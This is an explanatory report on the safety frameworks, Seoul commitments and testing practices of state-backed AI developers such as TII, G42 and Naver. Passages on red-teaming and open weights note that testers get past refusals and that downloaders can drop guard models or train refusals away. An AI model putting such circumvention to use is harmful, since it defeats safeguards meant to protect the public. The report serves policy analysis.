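# Safety frameworks, documentation and red-teaming at state-backed AI model developers

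## Who the state-backed developers are and what safety documents a developer can publish

A state-backed AI developer is an organisation that builds AI models and that a government owns, funds or has officially selected. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. American and Chinese companies make the most capable ones. Other governments have started to pay for models of their own, partly to get a system that works well in the national language and partly to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. In *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, Chen (2026) attributes Japan's commitment of up to 1 trillion yen to the wish to rely less on US and Chinese technology.

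Few people outside a developer see its training runs or internal tests, so regulators, customers and researchers mostly have to judge its safety work by what it publishes. This is an imperfect guide, because a developer can test carefully without publishing anything, or ignore a good policy that it has published.

### Ties to the state

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi is the simplest case because it is a government research institute. According to TII's *Falcon Team*, it belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, which oversees technology research in the UAE. TII makes the Falcon models, including some small ones released in 2026. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) covered the January release of Falcon H1R 7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers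 that make up a model. In May, TII released Falcon Perception, which handles images and text and has 600 million parameters.

G42, also in Abu Dhabi, is harder to classify. Its investors include Microsoft and the US private equity firm Silver Lake, yet EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) calls it "sovereign-backed", with reason. The deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs its board (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*). The state fund Mubadala also took a stake, but did not disclose the size (Hit 96.7, *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*). This evidence supports little more than calling G42 "state-linked".

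Even this label may not last. A US Commerce Department rule of July 2026 lets G42 receive top-end AI chips without a licence, but the permission expires in April 2027 unless G42 becomes a US company or gets a renewal. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM they did not know what "becoming a US company" would involve. Incorporation in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority interest.

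Saudi Arabia's Arabic model family, ALLaM, has had two developers. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government body, built ALLaM and launched it in 2023, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models*. SDAIA's model team later moved to Humain, a company that started in May 2025 and, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*, also absorbed the Saudi Company for AI. The oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain in November 2026 for about $2.6 billion in cash. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* reports that the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, holds the remaining 51%. The Saudi state controls both shareholders. An analyst in EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) says that, on a cautious reading, the deal moves financial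 risk between state-controlled institutions.

SDAIA's researchers wrote the July 2024 paper on ALLaM. The 34-billion-parameter ALLaM behind the chat app that HUMAIN (2025) announced is a later model from a different organisation, so the tests in the paper may not cover it.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT selects private firms through a contest, which began with five teams: LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. In January 2026 the ministry dropped NC AI and Naver. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* reports the objection that Naver had fine-tuned existing overseas models when the programme required teams to train from scratch. Naver then indicated that it would not try to re-enter, according to KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển*. By August the remaining teams were LG, SK Telecom and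 Upstage, according to Lee (2026), *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Officials said the state's support for the next six months would be about 120 billion won in rented processors, or 40 billion per team, in a briefing transcribed in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. In late 2026, LG is therefore still a selected developer and Naver is a former one.

Sakana AI in Tokyo is also private, and its backers include Google and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group. Mint's *Google invests in Sakana AI to boost Gemini's presence in Japan* mentions a government-backed grant soon after the company's founding in 2023. Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project* reports that Sakana more recently won a place in the fourth phase of GENIAC, a generative AI programme supported by Japan's economy ministry (METI) and its technology agency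 NEDO. METI's much larger award of up to 1 trillion yen is for a corporate group that includes SoftBank, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*.

The remaining developers have no shareholders in the usual sense. AI Singapore is a government-funded national programme hosted by the National University of Singapore. OpenEuroLLM is an EU-funded consortium of European universities, companies and supercomputing centres. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus.

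| Developer | Tie to the state | Owner or host | Funder or selecting body | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII | Government research institute | Abu Dhabi government, through its research council | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon |
| G42 | State-linked company | Mubadala (size of stake undisclosed), Microsoft, Silver Lake and others | Its shareholders | Jais |
| SDAIA | State AI authority | Saudi government | Saudi government | ALLaM, until the move to Humain |
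| Humain | State-owned company | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | PIF and Aramco | ALLaM |
| Naver | Private firm, formerly in a national programme | Public shareholders | Ministry of Science and ICT, until January 2026 | HyperCLOVA X |
| LG AI Research | Private firm in a national programme | LG group | LG; Ministry of Science and ICT | EXAONE, K-EXAONE |
| Sakana AI | Private firm in a national programme | Private investors | Investors; METI and NEDO | Namazu, Fugu |
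| AI Singapore | Government-funded programme | National University of Singapore (host) | Singapore government | SEA-LION |
| OpenEuroLLM | Public consortium | No single owner | European Union | OpenEuroLLM models |
| Apertus team | Public consortium | EPFL, ETH Zurich, Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Swiss public institutions | Apertus |

### Five kinds of evidence

The least demanding safety document a developer can publish is a pledge, a public commitment that it usually signs alongside other companies. The main one here is the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which AI companies voluntarily promised to publish and follow a framework for severe risks. By signing, a developer publicly accepts some responsibility for those risks, but its signature is not evidence that it has acted on them since.

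A safety framework is a policy that a developer writes for itself, naming the severe risks it will look for and describing how it will test for them. It usually also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches them. A reader who wants to know what G42 intends to do if a model turns out to be useful for making a biological weapon would look in its safety framework.

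But a framework is a promise about future conduct, so even a strict one is not evidence that anyone ran a test. The developer can also revise it. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework of the US lab Anthropic. The first is dated September 2023, and four others are dated between February and May 2026. Frequent revision may be a good sign, since the technology changes quickly, but it means a reader has to check which version applied when a model came out.

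Test results appear in the model card or the technical report. A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and states its makeup, intended use, results and limits. A technical report is a paper on how the developer trained the model and how it performed. LG's report on K-EXAONE is a typical technical report. Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026) lists the report's contents as architecture, training methods and evaluation results. The leading US labs publish a much longer safety report, the system card, with each major model.

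All of these documents record tests on one model at one time. The developer picks the tests, and readers can't see the ones it left out. A good score also doesn't commit the developer to anything for the next version. A framework does make commitments about future models but doesn't report test results, so a developer that has published only one of the two leaves a real gap.

Red-teaming reports cover deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to make a model behave harmfully. A successful attack shows that a fault exists, with the transcript as evidence, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that a model is safe. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a common statistical rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the true success rate at about 1% (3 divided by the number of attempts). A 1% rate would still mean many harmful answers on a service with millions of users. The estimate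 also holds only for attacks like the ones tried, so a team that finds no faults when testing in English has learned little about the same model in Arabic or Thai.

A dangerous-capability result describes what a model could help someone do, or do itself, in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. This differs from the result of red-teaming for refusals, though people often confuse the two, because a model can refuse every request about pathogens and still have the knowledge. To measure ability, testers therefore need a version that doesn't refuse or a way around the refusals. Their result is best treated as a lower bound, since better prompts, extra software tools or further training might bring out more. Most of these tests are also indirect. A high score on virology questions isn't the same as competence in a laboratory, and it is hard to say how much the two differ.

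### How a developer makes a model

A safety test measures different things depending on which part of the system the testers examine, so the stages of production matter.

In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a vast collection of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The model gets most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, from this stage. Developers can limit the dangerous knowledge by removing material from the data beforehand. They also filter data for other reasons. LG, for example, told the Korea Herald that it had removed material with possible copyright problems from the K-EXAONE training sets.

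A newly pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer helpfully or to refuse. The developer adds those tendencies afterwards. It can train the model on written examples of good answers, or have people or other models rate pairs of answers and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. The Korea Herald's *LG's K-Exaone breaks into global top 10 AI rankings* reports that LG's later training of K-EXAONE included one method that learns from incorrect answers and another that refines outputs according to human preferences. Safety fine-tuning uses the same procedure, with harmful requests in the training set and refusals or careful answers as the target. It changes what the model tends to do but usually leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place.

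Some developers add a guard model, a separate model that screens prompts or answers for harmful content. This can provide considerable protection, but only in a service the developer controls from end to end. Several state-backed developers release open weights, meaning they publish the parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. A person who downloads the main model can leave out the guard, and can often remove the refusals with modest further training. A red-teaming score for a chat app with its guard switched on is therefore weak evidence about the downloadable model, even when the two share a name.

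Open weights also let a developer avoid the expense of training a model from scratch. Sakana AI built its early reputation on this. Its *Series B* announcement contrasts "training yet another large foundation model from scratch" with its own methods for combining existing ones. According to Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*, Sakana built its Namazu model by adapting models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek to Japanese language, culture and business. LMMarketCap describes one of the four ALLaM variants in SDAIA's paper as a 7-billion-parameter continuation of Meta's Llama 2, and another of the same size as a model SDAIA trained from scratch.

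A developer that works this way inherits whatever the original maker did or failed to do about safety, and often can't document it, because open weights rarely come with the training data. Further training can also weaken refusals that the original maker put in, so the base model's safety results don't carry over automatically and someone has to test again. Sakana plans to do the whole process itself with a model called Sawara. According to HeadTopics' *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始*, pretraining of the small version is due to start in December 2026, and its weights are due to be released in spring 2027.

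### Training compute

Several laws use the amount of computation that went into a model to decide which developers carry extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Developers don't always publish the total, but anyone can estimate it:

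C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters, the "experts" selected for each token, take part in each step. For these models, N should count only the active parameters. K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters in total and about 23 billion active. Each trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (23 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and LG would need about 72 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold. If N were mistakenly set to the total of 236 billion, the model would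 appear to reach the threshold at about 7 trillion tokens.

The estimate omits some of the computation needed to process long texts. It also omits failed runs and experiments, which use most of a developer's computing according to outside analyses that Sakana cites. For models built on another developer's weights, the estimate can be far too low. If D counts only the tokens that Sakana added to make Namazu, the result will be tiny because it excludes the much larger training runs by Meta or DeepSeek that the model builds on.

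## The Seoul commitments: what they require, who signed and who delivered

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including TII, G42 and Naver, and four more joined in February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anyone can check whether a company published its framework, but most of the other promises concern work inside the company.

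### What a signatory promises

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, reproduces all eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments. In Paragraph I, signatories promise to assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well its safeguards work and, where appropriate, the results of tests by outsiders.

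Under paragraph II, signatories set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards. They have to explain how they chose these thresholds and monitor how close each model comes to them. A threshold can refer to a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. For example, if a developer says it will withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, testers can try to find out whether a model does that. If the developer promises only to avoid "unacceptable biological risk", testers have no defined limit to check.

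Paragraph III requires signatories to set out how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft. Under paragraph IV, a developer whose model reaches a threshold may continue only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below that threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. This is the strongest promise in the text, though the developer sets the threshold and judges the remaining risk.

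For a developer that releases open weights, safety depends almost entirely on the decision whether to release, because it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, restated the institute's commitment to open-sourcing its language models in the UK government press release that announced the signing, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). That commitment is compatible with the Seoul commitments only if TII is willing to hold back a model that fails its tests.

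The remaining paragraphs cover improvement, governance and transparency. Signatories agree to keep investing in better methods (V) and to assign named roles and enough resources to the work (VI). They must report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit (VII). They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks (VIII), so a developer that allows no outside scrutiny can comply by saying so.

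Separately from the eight paragraphs, the signatories affirm a list of existing good practices, including internal and external red-teaming, and public reporting of a model's capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses. A good model card could cover much of this reporting.

Under the Seoul commitments, developers should consider test results from their "home government", the government of the country where they are headquartered. They should also take its advice on thresholds where appropriate and share with it details too sensitive to publish. For Anthropic or OpenAI, this means sharing information with an outside body. TII and G42 are too close to their home government for confidential sharing to provide much independent scrutiny. However, a government that owns a developer can order it to comply, which the US government cannot easily do with a private lab.

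The commitments contain no penalty for noncompliance, and nobody checks whether companies comply. Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the government's press release but said they would have to come with regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a similar view, describing voluntary commitments as a way to create a floor for consensus.

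Some regulation has followed. California can now fine large frontier developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and developers can use a framework to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, has moved more slowly. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed statutory access to models and a power to stop them among the gaps to fill.

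### Who signed

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, TII, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations were added on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

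Three of these 20 are state-backed or state-linked developers: G42, TII and Naver. Naver signed as an ordinary private firm, well before it entered the South Korean ministry's contest. LG AI Research, Sakana AI, AI Singapore, SDAIA, OpenEuroLLM and the institutions behind Apertus are not on the list. Humain isn't either, but it didn't exist until May 2025. It would be wrong to read much into these absences, because a developer may have declined to sign or nobody may have asked it to.

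### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

At the Seoul summit, LG AI Research signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge rather than the commitments. The two are easy to confuse, but the pledge is dated 22 May 2024, one day after the commitments. The copy in "The World and Japan" Database, *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), lists 14 original companies, plus Cisco, which joined that August. Besides LG, the South Korean signatories are Naver, Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom, Kakao and KT.

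| Subject | Seoul commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI in general |
| Risk assessment | Before deployment; before and during training as appropriate | Research to enable safety evaluations across the life cycle, where appropriate |
| Thresholds | Define, explain and monitor them | None |
| Safeguards | Explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds | "Endeavor to implement appropriate safeguards" that respect the law |
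| Halting | No development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | None |
| Governance | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Adopt internal risk management policies; monitor and respond to safety incidents |
| Outside tests | Consider results from independent evaluators and home governments, as appropriate | Consider results from bodies such as an AI safety institute, where appropriate |
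| Publication | A safety framework, then reports on its implementation | No specific document |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | None |

Much of the Pledge covers subjects other than safety. Signatories also promise to keep investing in AI, train professionals, help start-ups and offer services to vulnerable people.

The Pledge is far weaker than the Seoul commitments on severe risks. LG promised to have a risk management policy but not to publish it, and the Pledge sets no conditions under which LG would stop work on a model. But the Pledge covers every EXAONE model, not only frontier models, and it includes a duty to respond to safety incidents, which is missing from the commitments' eight paragraphs.

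LG's signature on the Pledge is better read as general support for the Seoul commitments than as indirect acceptance of their thresholds and promise to halt. The companies that signed the Pledge "recognize" the commitments, along with other international texts, and say they will work in line with them. But Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung signed both documents, which would have been pointless if the Pledge already contained those terms.

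Of the three teams still in South Korea's national programme in August 2026, LG and SK Telecom had signed only the Pledge, and Upstage had signed neither document. Naver, the only contestant to have signed the stronger document, had left the programme in January for unrelated reasons.

### Who delivered

Naver and G42 both met the deadline. Naver published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024, within about a month of signing. G42 announced its own on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit, and Aletihad reported that the framework included capability thresholds and independent governance.

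METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists TII among the companies without a framework, alongside 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Stelling and colleagues name the same six in a text that also mentions a policy released in February 2026, so the six probably still had no framework at that point. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. METR notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a framework for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories broke the promise, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

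The other 12 signatories published a framework. State backing doesn't seem to explain which ones did. Two of the three state-backed signatories published one, as did ten of the other 17, but three is too few to support any comparison. Headquarters location looks more important. Nine of the 11 US signatories published a framework, but only three of the nine elsewhere did: Cohere, G42 and Naver. US firms had more practice, as several had written such policies before Seoul or were already working on them. They also face more pressure from journalists and researchers who read English.

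Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies capability thresholds in G42's framework but not in Naver's. This doesn't by itself put Naver in breach, because paragraph II permits other kinds of thresholds, but checking whether Naver's framework contains any requires reading it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged soon after the deadline that most of the original signatories had not met every part of the promise.

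Not every developer that published a framework kept to it. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. This wording makes the promise in paragraph IV hard to test, because a developer that considers a pause and decides against it has still met its commitment.

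### TII since the deadline

No published TII framework for severe risks was known as of November 2026, though TII may well have an internal one. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* describes TII's work as spanning "AI safety, evaluation and deployment frameworks", but doesn't name a document that would meet the Seoul promise.

TII's other announced safety work includes TRACE, an open standard for producing hardware-backed records of which software ran and under which policies. TII became a founding collaborator in August 2026, and it contributes cryptography and helps draft the specification, according to WAM's *TII joins TRACE as founding collaborator to advance sovereign AI trust* (2026). TRACE records could be useful for enforcing a safety framework. If a developer had approved one version of a model for use in hospitals, a record could help show that a hospital was running that version.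 But it would not help the developer decide whether the model was safe to approve, which is the purpose of thresholds and tests.

TII is also building AgentGuard, a layer of filters meant to stop AI agents from taking actions they shouldn't. Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) quotes Faisal Al Bannai, the head of TII's parent council, as saying that it won't catch every case. He also argued that a developer should not be the only one to declare its own model safe, and called for independent reviews and common benchmarks. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, under which outside review is optional. But independent reviewers would want to start with the developer's own thresholds, and TII hasn't published any.

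### Is a developer behind the frontier bound at all?

TII could argue that the commitments no longer apply to it. The signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and stated that every mention of a model in the text refers only to frontier models.

TII's recent models are far below that level. Al Bannai said that TII first competed at the frontier, then turned to smaller, specialised systems. The largest Falcon-H1 model has 34 billion parameters, and TII would have to train it on about 49 trillion tokens to reach the EU's compute threshold. *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* (Gulf News, October 2026) covers Falcon-Emirati, a model of the Emirati dialect. It has 7 billion parameters and would need about 238 trillion tokens. On a literal reading of the commitments, a developer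 that makes only models like these has nothing to assess. There is also a practical case for leniency, since expensive tests for catastrophic risk on a small dialect model could take staff away from faults that are more likely to hurt its users.

The argument is weaker when applied to publication. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework by a fixed date, and the text doesn't exempt companies that had fallen behind by then. If trailing developers owed nothing, several companies' signatures would have meant little from the start. G42 and Naver apparently disagreed with that reading, since they published frameworks without having one of the world's most capable models.

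The definition also shifts over time because it compares a model with the best ones then available, whereas a model's danger depends on what it can help someone do. A model as capable as the leading systems of May 2024 would have counted as frontier then and wouldn't now, but it would be no less useful to someone trying to make a weapon. It may add little risk if newer models are just as easy to misuse. But if the newer models are available only through monitored services and the trailing model has open weights, that person could still prefer the trailing one.

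A framework for a developer behind the frontier can be short. METR has drafted an example, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. In a similar document, TII could state which abilities would concern it, how it would notice a Falcon model approaching them and what it would do next. Most of the tests could wait until a model came closer to those abilities. TII probably owed the public a framework in February 2025 and still does, but that framework would probably require little testing of a model like Falcon-Emirati.

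Even full compliance would leave much uncovered. Al Bannai said that scrutiny should depend on where people use AI, and contrasted writing an email with decisions in hospitals or traffic. According to WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026), TII's new models could support healthcare and government services. A small model well short of the frontier can do real harm in those settings, and the Seoul commitments were not meant to address that harm.

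### The Hiroshima Process and the New Delhi commitments

Developers can also report on their safety work through the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies started in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a reporting tool for the process on 7 February 2025, the same day the four companies joined the Seoul list. Developers can use the tool to upload accounts of their safety and transparency efforts, according to MLex, which names OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google as early supporters but no state-backed developer. The Business Pledge signatories, including LG and Naver, recognised the code of conduct in 2024, but no reports by LG, Naver, Sakana AI, TII or G42 have been found.

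The newest promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, date from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with BharatGen, Sarvam, Gnani and Soket AI, four Indian developers that India's government supports through its national AI programme. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) gives the same nine names "among others", so more state-backed developers may have signed.

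In New Delhi, the companies promised to publish statistics on how people use AI, drawn from anonymised data, by the next summit in Switzerland. They also promised to evaluate how well their systems work in a selection of languages and cultural settings, and they can choose the systems and benchmarks.

Neither promise involves severe risks, thresholds or halting a model, although Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls them "a pair of safety commitments". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the summit as a shift in the global agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development. The language evaluations could still help with safety if developers used them to check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Hindi or Tamil. But the published wording is about performance and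 the quality of users' experience, so a developer could keep the promise without testing refusals.

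## How the G42 and Naver safety frameworks work

The core of a safety framework is a set of if-then rules that tie test results to responses. The responses can be further tests, stronger safeguards or a pause, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading US labs founded. G42's framework follows this pattern closely. Naver's 2024 framework follows it in part, and its July 2026 revision largely abandons it.

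The usual trigger is a capability threshold. A limit on the risk itself, such as the expected number of deaths, would be more direct, but risk is very hard to measure. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) presents capability as a compromise, since it is easier to measure than risk and tracks danger better than compute does. Capability is still an indirect measure of harm.

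### G42: from test to decision

G42 wrote its framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI developers manage risk. Both groups also assess published frameworks, so their favourable judgements of this one deserve some caution.

G42's framework sets thresholds for two capabilities, in wording that METR reproduces. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps someone design a new weapon that could do much more damage. It crosses the cybersecurity threshold if it automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. When G42 launched the framework, it also listed autonomous decision-making among the risks with thresholds. However, its summary of the framework treats autonomous operation and manipulation only as possible additions, and the framework currently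 has no threshold for loss of control.

G42 starts testing with benchmarks, some public and some its own. It presumes that its model is safe if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model already found to be definitely below the threshold. This is sensible for a developer behind the frontier, because it avoids repeating expensive tests that a stronger model has already passed. But it relies on another organisation's testing and assumes that benchmark scores track dangerous ability. A model that works best in Arabic could score lower on an English biology benchmark than its knowledge of biology would justify. G42 says only that it "may" test such models in their own language.

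If the benchmarks can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 runs in-depth evaluations. Testers try to bring out everything the model can do by improving the prompts, giving it software tools and training it further, partly to get past its refusals.

The result determines how much protection the model needs. G42 has four levels of deployment measures, which protect against misuse by users, and four levels of security measures, which protect against theft.

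| Level | Deployment: resistance to misuse | Security: resistance to theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No measures specific to catastrophic capabilities | No measures specific to catastrophic capabilities; open release possible |
| 2 | Even a determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft by a criminal, terrorist or state-sponsored group is highly unlikely |
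| 3 | Withstands sophisticated attempts at misuse | Withstands concerted attempts with state support |
| 4 | Withstands concerted attempts with state support | Withstands concerted attempts with state support |

G42's top two security levels have nearly the same standard, so it is hard to see how an auditor would tell them apart. G42's summary lists concrete measures for level 3, including encryption and a requirement that several people approve access to the weights, but describes the measures for level 4 only as "maximum security measures".

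G42 promises that once a model reaches a current threshold, the company will write a more advanced threshold that calls for a higher level, such as level 3. This implies that the current thresholds call for level 2. Reaching one would therefore also rule out publishing the model's weights, since G42 can't protect weights it has published. The deployment measures apply only to products that G42 deploys externally, so only the security measures would cover a dangerous model that its own staff use.

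G42 has two halting rules. If it can't reach the necessary deployment level, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't reach the necessary security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. The pause rule is fairly strict, but "restricted" is vaguer because it could mean no release at all or release to a short list of customers.

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) names Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, as the board's leader. The board refers serious breaches to G42's Executive Leadership Committee, which also approves changes to the framework. Both bodies are therefore made up of G42's own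 managers, and the board's leader is part of the management that the board is supposed to check.

G42's framework provides for an annual external review of its "adequacy", meaning whether the rules are good enough. In its launch announcement, G42 described annual external reviews "to ensure compliance", which would check whether the company follows the rules. Outsiders would learn much more from a compliance review, but the framework does not clearly commit G42 to one.

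### Naver's 2024 framework

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) divides severe risks into loss of control and misuse, and handles them with separate tools. It defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". Its main example of misuse is the development of biochemical weapons.

Naver's risk assessment scale for loss of control sorts AI systems into three technology levels. Naver aims to evaluate "frontier" systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. "Hyperscale" systems have no evaluation schedule, and Naver deferred the schedule for "future" systems until their capabilities become clearer. A sixfold gain in performance has no obvious meaning, so Naver suggests training compute as an indicator. A model with twice the parameters and three times the training tokens would take six times the compute and trigger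 an early evaluation.

Naver sets a schedule for testing but doesn't specify the tests, or a result that would require it to change or stop anything. It is also unclear whether the schedule ever applied to Naver's own models. Naver defines frontier AI as having the top capabilities available now or soon, but in the same document it describes its Korean model as "hyperscale". On a literal reading, that model might need no scheduled evaluation for loss of control.

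Naver's tool for misuse is a matrix with clearer consequences.

| Use of the system | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until Naver adds safety measures |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

The matrix suits ordinary product decisions. A general chatbot that gives instructions for making weapons stays off the market until Naver fixes it, and a specialised chemistry tool might go only to qualified researchers. But Naver sets no test for whether the need for safeguards is low or high. Different teams are supposed to estimate the probability of a risk together, but Naver does not state what probability would count as high.

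Naver could treat "do not deploy" in the bottom-right cell as either a ban or a delay. Elsewhere in the document, it writes that it will deploy a system that needs safeguards once it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* describes this rule as applying whatever the system's purpose.

Naver's 2024 framework meets the part of its Seoul promise about thresholds weakly at best. The line between low and high need is a threshold of a sort, but Naver itself judges whether a model has crossed it.

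Naver's decision process goes higher up the company than G42's. Naver's Future AI Center discusses risks with the teams involved, a risk management working group chooses which issues to raise, and the board of directors or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Directors are usually further from product deadlines than managers, but they depend on the working group to tell them when there is a problem.

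### Naver's 2026 revision

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, shifts attention from models to the services built on them. Naver now calls the 2024 version a "beta". It reasonably argues that one service may combine several models, some from other companies, and that the same model can be harmless in a shopping assistant but dangerous in a medical service. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver has already applied the accompanying review process to AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June.

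The new classification covers three groups that Naver wants to protect: users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". For each, it includes threats to life and physical safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination. A new matrix then determines how Naver responds. If a service belongs to a high-risk field under South Korea's AI Basic Act and could have a high impact, Naver assesses it before launch and keeps evaluating it afterwards. A general service with a high expected impact needs safety measures suited to its context before launch. For a general service with narrow use and low impact, Naver sets basic measures and makes improvements after launch.

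In March 2026, Naver also set up an AI Safety Center, a dedicated safety staff that the 2024 framework did not describe. The center guides the teams that build and run services, and the board still has the final say.

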